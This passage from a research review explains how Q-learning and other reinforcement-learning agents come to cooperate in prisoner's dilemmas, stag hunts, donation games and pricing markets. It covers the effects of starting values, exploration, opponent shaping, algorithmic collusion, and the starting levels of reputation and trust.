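To help, optimistic estimates for cooperating must therefore be higher than what the agents get from defecting or alternating, so that the agents try cooperation and then keep to it. But the estimate for continuing to cooperate should not be higher than the payoff cooperation can yield. Raising every Q-value by a large amount would meet the first requirement but not the second.

### Getting optimistic values from a random partner

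The starting values of neural networks are hard to set by hand, so Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the agent with completely random play. An agent whose partner cooperates half the time learns to defect in every situation, which is the initial policy the theorem needs. It also learns optimistic values, because it earns much higher rewards with a random partner than with one that always defects.

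With the payoffs above, such an agent ends up valuing defection at 7.25 and cooperation at 7.05 in all four situations. Both values are well above 5, so the agent's estimate for defection soon falls when both agents defect. These values break the two extra conditions, since 7.05 is above 6.5 and Q(DD, D) is higher than Q(CC, C). With a step size of 0.1 and no exploration, the agents still learn Pavlov and cooperate permanently from the tenth round. Random play makes the uncooperative action look better at first, both here and in the stag hunt. But here it also makes the agents overestimate the value of defection, and they try cooperating once that estimate falls.

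The deep Q-learning experiment used this method. Bertrand and colleagues trained a small network against a random opponent for 500 iterations (600 according to their table of settings), then trained it in self-play while lowering the exploration rate from 0.5 to 0.01. The discount factor was 0.8. Over five runs, the agents went from always defecting to playing Pavlov after roughly 6,000 iterations. Unlike the agents in the proof, they first began to cooperate after a mismatch, a response they later unlearned. The experiment had no control group that skipped the training against a random opponent, so it does not show how much that training contributed.

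### Adding exploration

In the second theorem, each agent chooses its less favoured action with a small probability ε. If the starting values meet the same conditions and both ε and the step size α are small enough, the agents reach Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability. This takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

The proof bounds the effect of random moves. One update can change a Q-value by at most α times the range of rewards, divided by 1 − γ. With rewards between 1.8 and 3.8, that is 5α, or 0.5 for a step size of 0.1. This is large compared with the gaps in the example, so a single badly timed random move can matter. With smaller steps, many such moves would have to occur close together to change the course of learning, which is unlikely when the exploration rate is low.

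Bertrand and colleagues checked this with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination of step size and exploration rate, all from an optimistic start. Smaller values of both made cooperation more likely. At an exploration rate of 0.2, the agents never learned to cooperate, because the Pavlov strategy is no longer stable when partners make that many random moves.

The theorem shows that agents reach a cooperative policy, but not that they keep it. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies what happens when agents never stop exploring. The agents play the same kind of game, with separate Q-tables and random starting values. They keep moving between policies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time they spend in each. They conjecture that, for small enough step sizes, these shares eventually settle at the same levels wherever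 the agents began.

If so, optimistic values affect only how soon agents first cooperate. The long-run share of cooperation depends on how easily random events push agents out of Pavlov, compared with out of always defecting. Meylahn and Schäfer estimate this from the gap between the two Q-values in each situation, because a wider gap takes more bad luck to reverse. Their rule predicted well whether cooperative policies would dominate in simulations, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

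### What the shared table assumes

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the main limitation of their analysis. When one agent's estimate for defection falls, its partner's falls by the same amount at the same time, so both switch to cooperation together. Two agents with separate tables might switch at different times. The first to cooperate would get a reward of 1.8 instead of 3.6, and might learn not to cooperate.

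In simulations cited with the proof, agents with separate tables still play Pavlov most of the time, though they keep switching between policies. The proof does not cover such agents, so it fits a developer who trains a policy against a copy of itself better than two rival firms that each train their own.

### How sellers with separate tables lock in a price

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) studies rival firms that set prices. Its proofs allow any number of firms, each with its own Q-table, and any finite list of prices. Each firm sees the prices everyone charged in the previous round. Here, cooperating means charging a high price, and defecting means undercutting the others.

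Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, define algorithmic collusion as learning algorithms setting prices above the competitive level without being programmed to. This benefits sellers at their customers' expense. They cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose 28 per cent in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software, but did not change in markets with only one station. They add that researchers still dispute how serious the threat is in other markets, and that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

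In the model of Chica and colleagues, sellers experiment with prices until a deadline and then always charge the price with the highest Q-value. They charge a high price permanently if two conditions hold at the deadline. First, the high price has the highest Q-value both after the last prices the sellers charged and after a round in which everyone charged the high price. Second, after such a round, no other price has a Q-value above the true value of everyone charging the high price forever. The sellers' later profits then never give them a reason to switch, and because they no longer try other prices, they never correct their estimates of what undercutting would earn.

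The starting table alone can bring this about. If the initial Q-values are random, the high price's value may by chance start so far above the others that brief experimentation cannot close the gap. Chica and colleagues prove that this has a positive probability, but the probability they guarantee is below 1 in 256 with two sellers and two prices, and it shrinks rapidly as the number of prices grows. The guarantee also requires the step sizes during experimentation to add up to less than one-quarter, which allows only two rounds at a step size of 0.1.

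Lock-in can also happen when every Q-value starts at zero. Suppose that, by chance, all the sellers charge the high price in every experimental round. The Q-value of the high price rises, while the Q-values of the untried prices stay at zero. At the deadline the high price has the highest Q-value, so the sellers charge it from then on. The proven minimum probability is again small, at most 1 in 16 for two sellers with two prices and about 1 in 50,000 with 15 prices. These figures count only the path on which no seller tries another price, so they are a poor guide to how often lock-in occurs.

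The same argument works for the competitive price. If sellers happen to charge it throughout the experimental phase and make some profit, they may keep charging it and never discover that they would all earn more at a higher price. Sellers whose Q-values all start at zero can therefore reach either outcome, depending on their early random choices. The argument fails if competition drives profits to zero, because the Q-value of the competitive price then stays at zero, the same as those of the untried prices.

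Starting values of zero are in effect pessimistic in this model, since profits are never negative. They have the opposite effect to the optimistic values in the Pavlov proof. An agent that starts from zero may stick with the first action that earns a profit and never try another, so it keeps cooperating or competing depending on which it tried first.

### Cooperation through punishment and cooperation through ignorance

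Chica and colleagues use a distinction that Calvano and colleagues drew in 2023 between genuine and spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, sellers keep prices high by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. Collusion is spurious if undercutting would be profitable but the algorithms have failed to discover this, as happens when they lock in after starting from a table of zeros.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that an agent's partner cooperates whatever happens, which Chica and colleagues call naive collusion. The agent gets 9 by cooperating forever and 3.8/(1 − 0.6) = 9.5 by defecting forever, so if it keeps cooperating, it does so only because it does not know that defecting earns more. Against a grim-trigger partner, defecting earns 3.8 once and 2 in every later round, a discounted total of 6.8, which is less than the 9 from cooperating. An agent that knew its partner's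 policy would therefore exploit the naive partner and cooperate with the grim-trigger one. But as long as neither player defects, an observer sees the same unbroken cooperation in both cases.

Pavlov agents are harder to classify. Their policy is an equilibrium, so their cooperation would survive if they learned everything about each other. But in the version of the proof without exploration, they never experience punishment, so they cannot have learned from it. Optimistic starting values also do not always lead to an equilibrium policy like theirs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, note that Calvano and colleagues classed the high prices that follow from optimistic starts as spurious.

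The usual test for genuine collusion is to force one seller to cut its price for a single round and see how its rival responds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, stopped their learning and ran this test. The rival also cut its price in nearly every pair, and both sellers then returned to their earlier pattern in 98 per cent of pairs, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.

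However, forcing a seller to raise its price provoked a similar price cut from the rival in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of previous prices led back to the same pattern, so the sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's best possible reply to its partner's fixed policy. The single-round price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best reply raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by changing its policy. Most of these high prices therefore lasted because the sellers had not found a more profitable policy.

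This matters for regulation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes to prevent collusion by detecting and dismantling the punishments behind it, based on earlier findings that Q-learning sellers punish undercutting. If sellers keep prices high through ignorance, there may be no working punishment to dismantle. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that spurious collusion can arise even among Q-learners with no memory, which cannot punish a rival's price cut.

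Cooperation that depends on agents not knowing what other actions would earn can break down when they find out. Chica and colleagues cite simulations in which sellers also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, using the profits those prices would have earned. These sellers priced competitively, whereas sellers that learned only from their own choices could keep prices close to the monopoly level.

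More exploration can have a similar effect, although the algorithms' owners may not choose enough of it to end collusion. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, lets the owners of two memoryless Q-learners choose how much their algorithms explore. In simulations, the algorithm that explores more learns sooner that defection earns more and exploits the slower one, so each owner has a reason to raise the exploration rate. This reduces cooperation, but Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this contest between owners, both still earn more than they would if their algorithms always defected.

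## Simulations that vary the starting policy and the learning rule

A difference of one percentage point in the share of agents that start out cooperating can decide whether a population ends up cooperating or defecting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* by simulating 10,000 Q-learners in a stag hunt. Other researchers have looked for learning rules that make the outcome depend less on the starting conditions.

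### A population on either side of the threshold

In this stag hunt, two agents get 6 each for hunting stag together and 2 each for hunting hare together. If only one hunts stag, it loses 8 and the other loses 2. (The paper prints the 8 without its minus sign, but only −8 gives the threshold it reports.) The formula for p* gives a threshold of 10/18, or about 0.556. In each round, one randomly chosen agent plays against all the others and updates its Q-table using its average reward. The population moved to stag when 56 per cent of the agents started out hunting stag, but to hare when 55 per cent did, a difference of 100 agents.

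The result is this sharp partly because each reward is an average over 9,999 games, so chance has little effect. Zhang and colleagues also chose the starting Q-values so that only the initial share of stag hunters would matter. They set every value below the long-run value of any habit an agent could settle into. As an agent repeats its habit, its estimate for that action rises, so it switches only if random exploration turns up something better. If the starting values had been high, agents might have abandoned their first action at once, and the initial share would have predicted less. The evidence for the flip is a plot of cooperation over time for each start, not a success rate over many runs.

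The same agents cannot sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They remember only their own previous action, so they cannot respond to a defection. Cooperation falls to about 1 per cent, which is what random exploration alone produces.

### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) compared optimistic and pessimistic starts for pairs of Q-learners with separate tables. Each agent remembered what both had done in the previous round. The main simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, step size and exploration rate, with 100 games of a million rounds per combination.

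In these games, mutual defection is worth 0 and defecting against a cooperator is worth 1. Mutual cooperation is worth r, which lies between 0 and 1, and cooperating against a defector is worth −s. The optimistic start sets every Q-value to r/(1 − γ), the value of mutual cooperation forever, and the pessimistic start sets every Q-value to 0, the value of mutual defection forever.

Agents with pessimistic values cooperated less across the whole range of games. The boundary between games that favour cooperation and games that favour defection stayed in about the same place, but cooperation rose less steeply across it. Schaefer shows the size of the difference in cooperation only in plots.

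The update rule may explain why the start matters. The table shows how the first round changes an agent's estimate for the action it just took.

| First round | Optimistic start | Pessimistic start |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | No change | Rises |
| Both defect | Falls | No change |
| Agent defects alone | Rises | Rises |
| Agent cooperates alone | Falls | Falls |

As in the Pavlov proof, optimistic values drive agents away from mutual defection, while pessimistic values give them no reason to leave it.

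A starting value can still matter after a million rounds because agents update a Q-value only when they visit the situation it belongs to. At an exploration rate of 0.01, two agents that otherwise always defect will both cooperate by accident in only about 25 of a million rounds. With a step size of 0.01, 25 updates leave 78 per cent of the weight on the starting value. If the long-run behaviour of Q-learners is the same from every start, as Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture, that behaviour may take far more than a million rounds to appear.

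Schaefer counts a pair as cooperative if the agents recover from mutual defection and neither is stuck being exploited more than half the time. Pairs that play Pavlov meet this definition, but so do pairs that always cooperate and pairs that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and neither of those policies is an equilibrium. Grim trigger can be an equilibrium but does not meet the definition. The comparison therefore shows that optimistic values lead to more cooperative behaviour, but not how much of that behaviour is a cooperative equilibrium.

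### Does optimism favour cooperation or prolong exploration?

Schaefer's optimistic values are the same for both actions, so they do not favour cooperation directly. They make agents keep exploring as long as the results fall short of mutual cooperation, but this exploration differs from making random moves.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where optimism helps agents cooperate but more random moves hinder them, which suggests that optimism does more than prolong exploration. Two Q-learners without memory play the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays c to give its partner a larger benefit b. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, yet agents with sufficiently optimistic values end up cooperating most of the time if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b). This limit is about 29 per cent when the benefit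 is twice the cost.

The two agents stay near the point where both actions have the same Q-value. While cooperating has a slightly higher Q-value, they mostly cooperate, and their rare defections slowly raise the Q-value of defecting. Once defecting has the higher Q-value, both agents defect and the reward for defecting collapses. Its Q-value then drops quickly, and they return to cooperation. In a simple version of the model where both agents switch together, with b = 2c and an exploration rate of 10 per cent, they cooperate about 89 per cent of the time.

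Geng and colleagues call this a pseudo-equilibrium, because each agent would still earn more by defecting. Above the exploration limit, the agents learn this and cooperation disappears. Optimistic values therefore make mutual defection look worse than the alternative, an effect that random exploration cannot replace. This can lead agents to a policy such as Pavlov in the repeated game, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, but in the one-shot game it only sustains the mistaken estimate that cooperating earns more.

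The two explanations still need a direct test in the repeated game. One test would be to give agents with pessimistic values a long early phase of random moves and see whether they catch up with the optimistic ones.

### How the learners compare with people

Schaefer also compared Q-learners with people, using data that Dal Bó and Fréchette had collected from laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The data covered 24 combinations of payoffs and discount factor. For each combination, Schaefer compared the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game with the average share of cooperative Q-learner pairs in the 100 most similar simulated settings. The correlation between the two shares was above 0.8. It was high with both sets of starting values, but the optimistic values predicted human cooperation better.

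The correlation means that people and Q-learners tend to cooperate in the same games, but not that they cooperate equally often or learn in the same way. People arrive at the laboratory with expectations about each other and need only a few games to learn, while the Q-learners played a million rounds.

To find similar settings, Schaefer built on a measure that economists already used to predict human cooperation. If players can choose only between grim trigger and always defecting, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, with grim trigger as the stag choice. The measure is the threshold p* of that stag hunt, and a lower threshold predicts more cooperation.

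Schaefer's own measure also accounts for how strongly learning pulls agents towards each outcome. The two measures gave different predictions for only one of the human experiments. The threshold there was 0.35, which should favour cooperation, but Schaefer's measure narrowly predicted defection. Fewer than half of the 20 participants cooperated, which supports Schaefer's measure, but one small experiment is not conclusive.

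Policy gradient agents can fail to cooperate in games where people do. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The reward was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and each game had a 5 per cent chance of ending after every round. They varied the reward for defecting against a cooperator and set the loss from cooperating alone at 1.5 times that reward. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or Pavlov. They cooperated reliably only when the reward for defecting against a cooperator was 0.5, less than the reward for mutual cooperation, so that the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

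These games were not especially unfavourable to cooperation. For example, if exploiting a cooperator gives a reward of 2, an agent should prefer grim trigger to always defecting as long as its partner has at least a one in seven chance of playing grim trigger. But policy gradient agents make small changes to their current policy rather than comparing whole policies, and their partner's current behaviour may not reward cooperation at all.

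The agents in this experiment began every game with their memory set as if both had just cooperated. This did not set their policy, and a policy that ignores that memory gives its partner no reason to cooperate.

### Exploration as a substitute for a good start

In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) examine whether exploration can make up for a bad start. In their example, an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a Q-learner. For each of the Q-learner's possible starting values, they calculate the highest average reward the agent could achieve.

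When the Q-learner always took the action with the higher Q-value, it could earn a high average reward from some starting values, but from others it could do no better than −2, the payoff for mutual defection. A Q-learner that starts with a very low estimate for cooperating may never try it, as in the Pavlov proof.

The dependence disappeared when the Q-learner explored in a way that Kim and colleagues call "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". This requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, while the share of random moves falls to zero. With an exploration rate of 1/t in round t, the number of random moves keeps growing forever, whereas a rate of 1/t² produces fewer than two random moves on average, however long the agent plays.

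Kim and colleagues also prove a general version. If all the agents' learning is noisy, the noise fades slowly enough, and every policy can be reached from every other, the agents' long-run behaviour does not depend on their starting policies. If only one agent's learning is noisy, its own starting policy stops mattering but its partners' starting policies still matter, so a designer who controls only that agent cannot rely on its noisy learning to correct a partner's bad start.

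The theorem concerns infinitely long training, and exploration that fades slowly enough to satisfy it can still be very rare in practice. At a rate of 1/t, an agent makes only about 14 random moves in the first million rounds. Agents also may not cooperate even when the outcome doesn't depend on their starting policy. If noise favours mutual defection in the long run, as it does in risky stag hunts, exploration will eventually lead even agents that start out cooperating to defect. The example also measures what one agent could earn, which might include gains from exploiting its partner.

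An agent can also get a partner to switch actions by forgoing reward for a while. Kim and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents are rewarded only when they choose the same action, but each earns more from a different one. The partner was a Q-learner whose starting values favoured its own better action. A learner that discounted future rewards often ended up choosing that action too. Kim and colleagues' method, which maximises average reward over the indefinite future, kept choosing the other action and earned nothing until the partner's estimate of its favoured action had fallen far enough that the partner switched. Over 20 runs, the method consistently reached the outcome that paid it more. In a separate game where the same equilibrium was best for both agents, pairs using the method consistently found it, while pairs using the other methods sometimes settled on the worse one.

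### Responding slightly more cooperatively than the partner

Another approach builds reciprocity into the agents instead of relying on starting conditions. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) first trained a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, using different weights on the two agents' rewards. An agent can then blend the two according to a cooperation level from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). A neural network estimates the partner's level from its recent behaviour, and the agent sets its own level slightly higher.

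Wang and colleagues tested pairs of these agents in two grid games. In Fruit Gathering, agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other from the game with a beam. In Apple-Pear, each agent prefers one of two fruits but can also take the one its partner prefers. The researchers tried all four combinations of cooperative and defecting starts in both games, and the agents reached full cooperation every time. The paper gives detailed results only for the hardest case, where both agents start by defecting, and doesn't report a success rate over repeated runs.

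This result follows from the rule. If each agent aims for a cooperation level 0.05 above its partner's, two defectors need about 20 responses to reach full cooperation. No level in between is stable, because each agent always aims slightly higher than the other. Cooperation took only a few episodes in Apple-Pear but longer in Fruit Gathering, where a burst of beams from one agent can make the other defect too.

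When both agents follow the rule, the outcome no longer depends on the starting level. Against a partner that always defects, the agent stays close to defection and loses little. But the agents do not learn to reciprocate from their own rewards. Wang and colleagues build in that response, and both basic policies are ready before the test begins. The experiment therefore shows how to design agents that escape mutual defection, but it does not show that selfish learners will escape it.

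### Unequal learning rates

Selfish learners can escape mutual defection if some of them learn more slowly than others. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents that played the repeated donation game with one another and followed the gradient of their own average reward. Each agent's policy was to cooperate with probability p after its partner cooperated and with probability q after its partner defected. The agents started with random values of p and q, and the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost.

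When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended up playing generous tit-for-tat. These agents nearly always cooperated after cooperation and forgave about half of all defections. Their rewards were close to the highest the group could achieve.

Whether an agent gains by cooperating more depends on how strongly its partner responds. Wolfe and Plotkin measure this response as r = p − q. For each extra act of cooperation, the agent loses c and gets back br on average from its partner's response, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if r is greater than c/b, which is one-half here. Only about one in eight of the random starting policies meets this condition. At first, most agents do better by cooperating less, and forgiveness quickly falls to almost zero throughout the population.

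The outcome depends on how much reciprocity remains at that point. Agents with equal learning rates have lost too much and end up always defecting. In the mixed population, the slow learners have barely changed, so those that started out reciprocal still are, which gives the faster learners a reason to reciprocate too. The population then moves to tit-for-tat and becomes more forgiving.

Unequal learning rates change how the outcome depends on where agents start, but the outcome still depends on it. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that, from the unforgiving stage, some distributions of reciprocity lead to tit-for-tat and others to permanent defection. If learning rates vary enough, agents that start at random are more likely to reach this stage with enough reciprocity to end up at tit-for-tat. Unequal rates can also help cooperation recover after a disturbance, which Wolfe and Plotkin prove is impossible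 when all the rates are equal.

### Opponent shaping

The agents in Wolfe and Plotkin's model react to one another but don't anticipate how the others will learn. Opponent-shaping methods do, including the partner-aware method that Shcherbinin and colleagues use in the stag hunt. The best known is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A naive agent changes its policy to earn more against its partner's present policy, whereas a LOLA agent predicts how its partner will learn in response and changes its policy to earn more after that learning.

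Accounting for how a partner learns can give an agent a reason to reciprocate even when the partner defects. In the donation game, a partner gains from cooperating only if the agent's r is greater than c/b. An agent that cooperates more after cooperation and less after defection makes its partner's next learning step more cooperative. A naive agent ignores this benefit because it arrives only after the partner has learned. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this approach requires knowing the partner's learning rule and giving the partner enough time to learn.

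LOLA's results still depend on the starting policy, and even on how the agents store it. Suppose that b is 1, c is 0.5, and two agents cooperate 1 per cent of the time whatever happened in the previous round. Each predicts that its partner will learn at a rate of 0.2. If they store their probabilities directly, the incentive to shape the partner is about 40 times as strong as the selfish incentive to reduce p, so the agents begin to reciprocate.

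If the agents instead store the logarithm of the odds, as neural networks often do in effect, probabilities near zero become very hard to change. This weakens the shaping incentive much more than the selfish one, because shaping depends on changing both agents' policies. The selfish incentive is then about 260 times as strong as the shaping incentive, so p falls further instead of rising, even though the agents start with the same behavior as before.

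Zhao and colleagues developed proximal LOLA (POLA) in 2022 to address this problem. POLA limits each update by how much the agent's behaviour changes, not by how much its parameters change. The ideal version of POLA therefore changes two agents' behaviour in the same way if they start out behaving alike. They found that practical approximations of POLA learned to reciprocate more reliably than LOLA when the agents used neural networks.

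POLA removes a dependence on how agents represent their policies, but not necessarily on what those policies do. The experiments by Shcherbinin and colleagues bear more directly on starting behaviour. In both the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of their runs failed to reach cooperation even with partner-aware learning. Opponent shaping therefore enlarged the set of starting policies that lead to cooperation, but the starting policy still mattered.

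Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the short horizon of such methods. LOLA accounts for only one or a few of its partner's learning steps, and a partner that starts far from cooperation may need many more. Researchers have also used Advantage Alignment, a later form of opponent shaping, to train language models.

### Valuing the future

Greater patience can make cooperation stable, but from some starting conditions, agents still learn to defect. Geng and colleagues find that, for Q-learners in the repeated donation game, the earlier limit on the discount factor for Pavlov becomes c/(b − c), where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. Grim trigger requires a discount factor above c/b. If the benefit is three times the cost, the limit is one-half for Pavlov and one-third for grim trigger.

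In the simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents that began by always defecting still learned Pavlov because random variation in their experience pushed them out of the defecting basin. The amount of variation depends on the batch size, the number of interactions an agent averages over before it updates its Q-values. Smaller batches make the updates noisier and help agents escape sooner.

Geng and colleagues find that, in a stag hunt between copies of the same agent, the rate of switching between equilibria falls exponentially as batch size grows. Doubling the batch size therefore roughly squares the waiting time, so a switch that took about a thousand updates might take about a million. With large enough batches, agents that start out defecting will in practice keep defecting, even though they could eventually switch to cooperating.

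Noise can also push agents from cooperation back to defection. When exploration is rare, it favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, as it does in large groups. In risky stag hunts, the noise that helps agents escape a bad start therefore also makes a good start less likely to last.

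## Experiments with initial trust and initial reputation

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four starting reputations. The agents that began with the highest possible opinion of one another cooperated least. This is the most direct evidence on whether high initial trust helps learning agents, because most related experiments either changed how agents first behaved or did not vary the starting conditions.

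### How trust and reputation enter an agent

In these experiments, trust and reputation are numbers that agents update after each encounter. The effect of the starting number depends on how the agent uses it. Optimistic initial Q-values lead an agent to try another action as the values fall, but a high initial reputation has no effect unless the agent's learning or choice of action takes it into account.

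The simplest response to reputation is a fixed threshold. One type of agent that Song and colleagues wrote by hand defects unless its partner's reputation is above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation by 0.25 and defecting lowers it by the same amount. If a group of these agents starts at 0, nobody ever cooperates. If they all started at 1, they would all cooperate and every reputation would stay at 1. The starting reputation decides the outcome here because the designer has fixed what a high reputation means and how an agent earns it.

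*Words are not Wind* (2023) describes an evolutionary model with similarly fixed rules, in which players always begin by trusting each other. It argues that starting in total distrust would immediately end cooperation among players who cooperate only within agreed arrangements, but it does not simulate that case.

Reputation can also change the reward an agent learns from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent's reward combined its own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff. The neighbours' average reputation, from 0 to 1, set the weight on their payoff, so agents whose neighbours had good reputations were more prosocial. If an agent gains b by defecting, cooperating gives the higher combined reward when its neighbours' average reputation exceeds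 4b/(1 + 5b). That threshold is 0.27 when b is 0.1 and 0.56 when b is 0.47.

In this model, high starting reputations fade too fast to get agents over the threshold. In most of the simulations that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, two defections took an agent from the best reputation to the worst. The agents explored for about 10,000 rounds, cooperating roughly half the time, before the population moved towards cooperation or defection. At b = 0.47, some random starts led to about 80 per cent cooperation and others to complete defection, depending on whether a large enough cluster of cooperators survived. Zhao and colleagues tried high and low starting reputations, combined with high and low starting cooperation, but only at b = 0.1, where random starts lead to cooperation anyway.

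### Four starting reputations in COOPER

In COOPER, the learning method of Song and colleagues, agents learn how to rate one another and how to act from the game's rewards alone, with no built-in rule about who deserves a good reputation. Each agent rates every other agent between −1 and 1. At the start of a round, one neural network adjusts these ratings using those that the agent's neighbours share. The policy then chooses an action based on the partner's rating and on how the neighbours rate the agent itself. Afterwards, a second network revises the partner's rating based on the pair's last two encounters.

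Song and colleagues tested the starting ratings with ten agents in a donation game, where an agent that helped lost 0.3 and its partner gained 0.5. The agents shared ratings over a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few.

| Starting reputation | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 0.726 |
| −1 for everyone | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.48 |
| +1 for everyone | 0.38 |

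These are averages over six runs, so the order of the two middle rows could easily be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom rows is less likely to be. Starting at +1 instead of 0 reduced cooperation about as much as tripling the group to 30 agents did (0.398), and more than letting agents spread false ratings did (0.47).

Song and colleagues conjecture that starting ratings at +1 leaves no room to tell good partners from bad, because ratings can only fall, and once they have all fallen slightly, they no longer distinguish anyone. Ratings that start at −1 can only rise, but Song and colleagues suggest that agents tend to rate cooperators higher, which is still possible from the bottom of the scale. Ratings that start at 0 can move in either direction.

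The conjecture does not explain the poor result for random starts, since most random ratings can move in both directions. Random ratings may instead do harm because they make agents look different before any of them has acted. Song and colleagues also did not try a moderately high start such as 0.5, which would help to separate the effect of a good reputation from the effect of being at the end of the scale.

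The starting value also had more influence than an ordinary initialisation because, in COOPER, reputations return to it at the beginning of every 50-round episode throughout training, and any two agents meet only about five times per episode. Setting trust high only once, before learning begins, might have had a much smaller effect.

### Why +1 does not simply mean high trust

The agents learn what the ratings mean, so a designer who sets them all to +1 cannot know in advance how the agents will interpret them. Song and colleagues examined this in a fully connected group, where every agent shares ratings with every other. The agents learned to treat high ratings as favorable, at least in that they cooperated with partners rated above −0.3 and defected against those rated below −0.6.

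But an agent lowered its partner's rating by about 1 after cooperating with it and raised the rating by about 1 after defecting, which fits poorly with the suggestion that cooperators' reputations rise. Two agents that start at 0 therefore both cooperate, reduce each other to −1, both defect, return to 0 and begin again. They use the rating to alternate between cooperating and defecting.

Song and colleagues call this pattern an equilibrium because an agent that defects once when it should cooperate gains 0.5 and then loses 0.3 in the next round, for the same total of 0.2 that it would have earned anyway. However, they consider only a single deviation. Under their rule as written, an agent's rating of its partner depends only on the agent's own moves, so the agent would keep cooperating every other round with a partner that always defected. That partner would average 0.25 per round instead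 of 0.1. The simplified rule therefore does not describe a cooperative equilibrium, although the trained agents also respond to their own reputations, which might deter a permanent defector.

On the scale-free network, hubs learned a similar pattern, while agents with few connections cooperated more readily. Agents in the same group may therefore have responded differently to the same starting value of +1.

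### Starting with forced greed

Emergent Trust Learning (ETL) fixes the meaning of trust in advance. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, present it as an addition to existing learning agents. It comes from a Leiden University master's thesis with the same main title by Chen (2025), who calls the method Imitation Evolutionary Game Strategy, or IE-GS. After each step, the agent updates its trust T as follows:

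T ← T + αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T)

Here s measures how favourable the latest outcome was, d measures harm or dissatisfaction, and T̄ is the agent's long-run average trust. The parameters α, β and γ set the strength of each influence, and T stays between −1 and 1.

The main test is the Tower game, based on the film *The Platform*. Four agents live on four floors, and a platform with four units of food descends from the top. Each agent can eat zero, one or two units and needs one to survive. If the top two agents eat two each, the others get nothing. An agent's reward is the amount it eats, or −1 if it starves. The agents move to random floors after each round. An agent's trust rises with the share of food left when the platform reaches it and falls when the agent is very hungry.

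In the thesis, agents don't have to learn that trusting agents should eat less, because the action rule already links trust to eating less. An agent eats one unit if its trust is above 0.5 and it is not too hungry. It eats two if its trust is below −0.3 or it is very hungry, and otherwise it explores.

Agents start with a trust of 0. At the best-performing setting, α = 0.1, a half-full platform adds 0.05 to trust, so trust can pass 0.5 after just over ten good updates if the other two terms are small. This may be why ordinary runs had success rates of around 90 per cent almost from the first episode. The success rate is the share of agents that choose to eat no more than one unit, and an agent choosing at random among the three amounts would succeed two-thirds of the time.

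A curve this flat cannot show whether the agents learned to cooperate or just started well. Chen therefore forced all the agents to eat as much as they could, up to two units, for the first 200 episodes. Success was close to zero during this greedy phase but passed 90 per cent by about episode 3,000. Chen then compared greedy phases of three lengths, measuring how evenly the agents shared food (fairness) and how many chose exactly one unit (cooperation).

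| Length of greedy phase | Fairness recovers by about | Cooperation recovers by about |
|---|---|---|
| 200 episodes | Episode 1,000 | Episode 1,500 |
| 800 episodes | Episode 2,000 | Episode 2,000 |
| 2,000 episodes | Episode 3,000 | Episode 4,000 |

Chen concludes that a longer phase of forced greed delays cooperation but does not prevent it. Most of the delay is the phase itself. After it ended, fairness took roughly 800, 1,200 and 1,000 episodes to recover, and cooperation took roughly 1,300, 1,200 and 2,000. Making the phase ten times longer therefore lengthened recovery by about a quarter for fairness and about half for cooperation.

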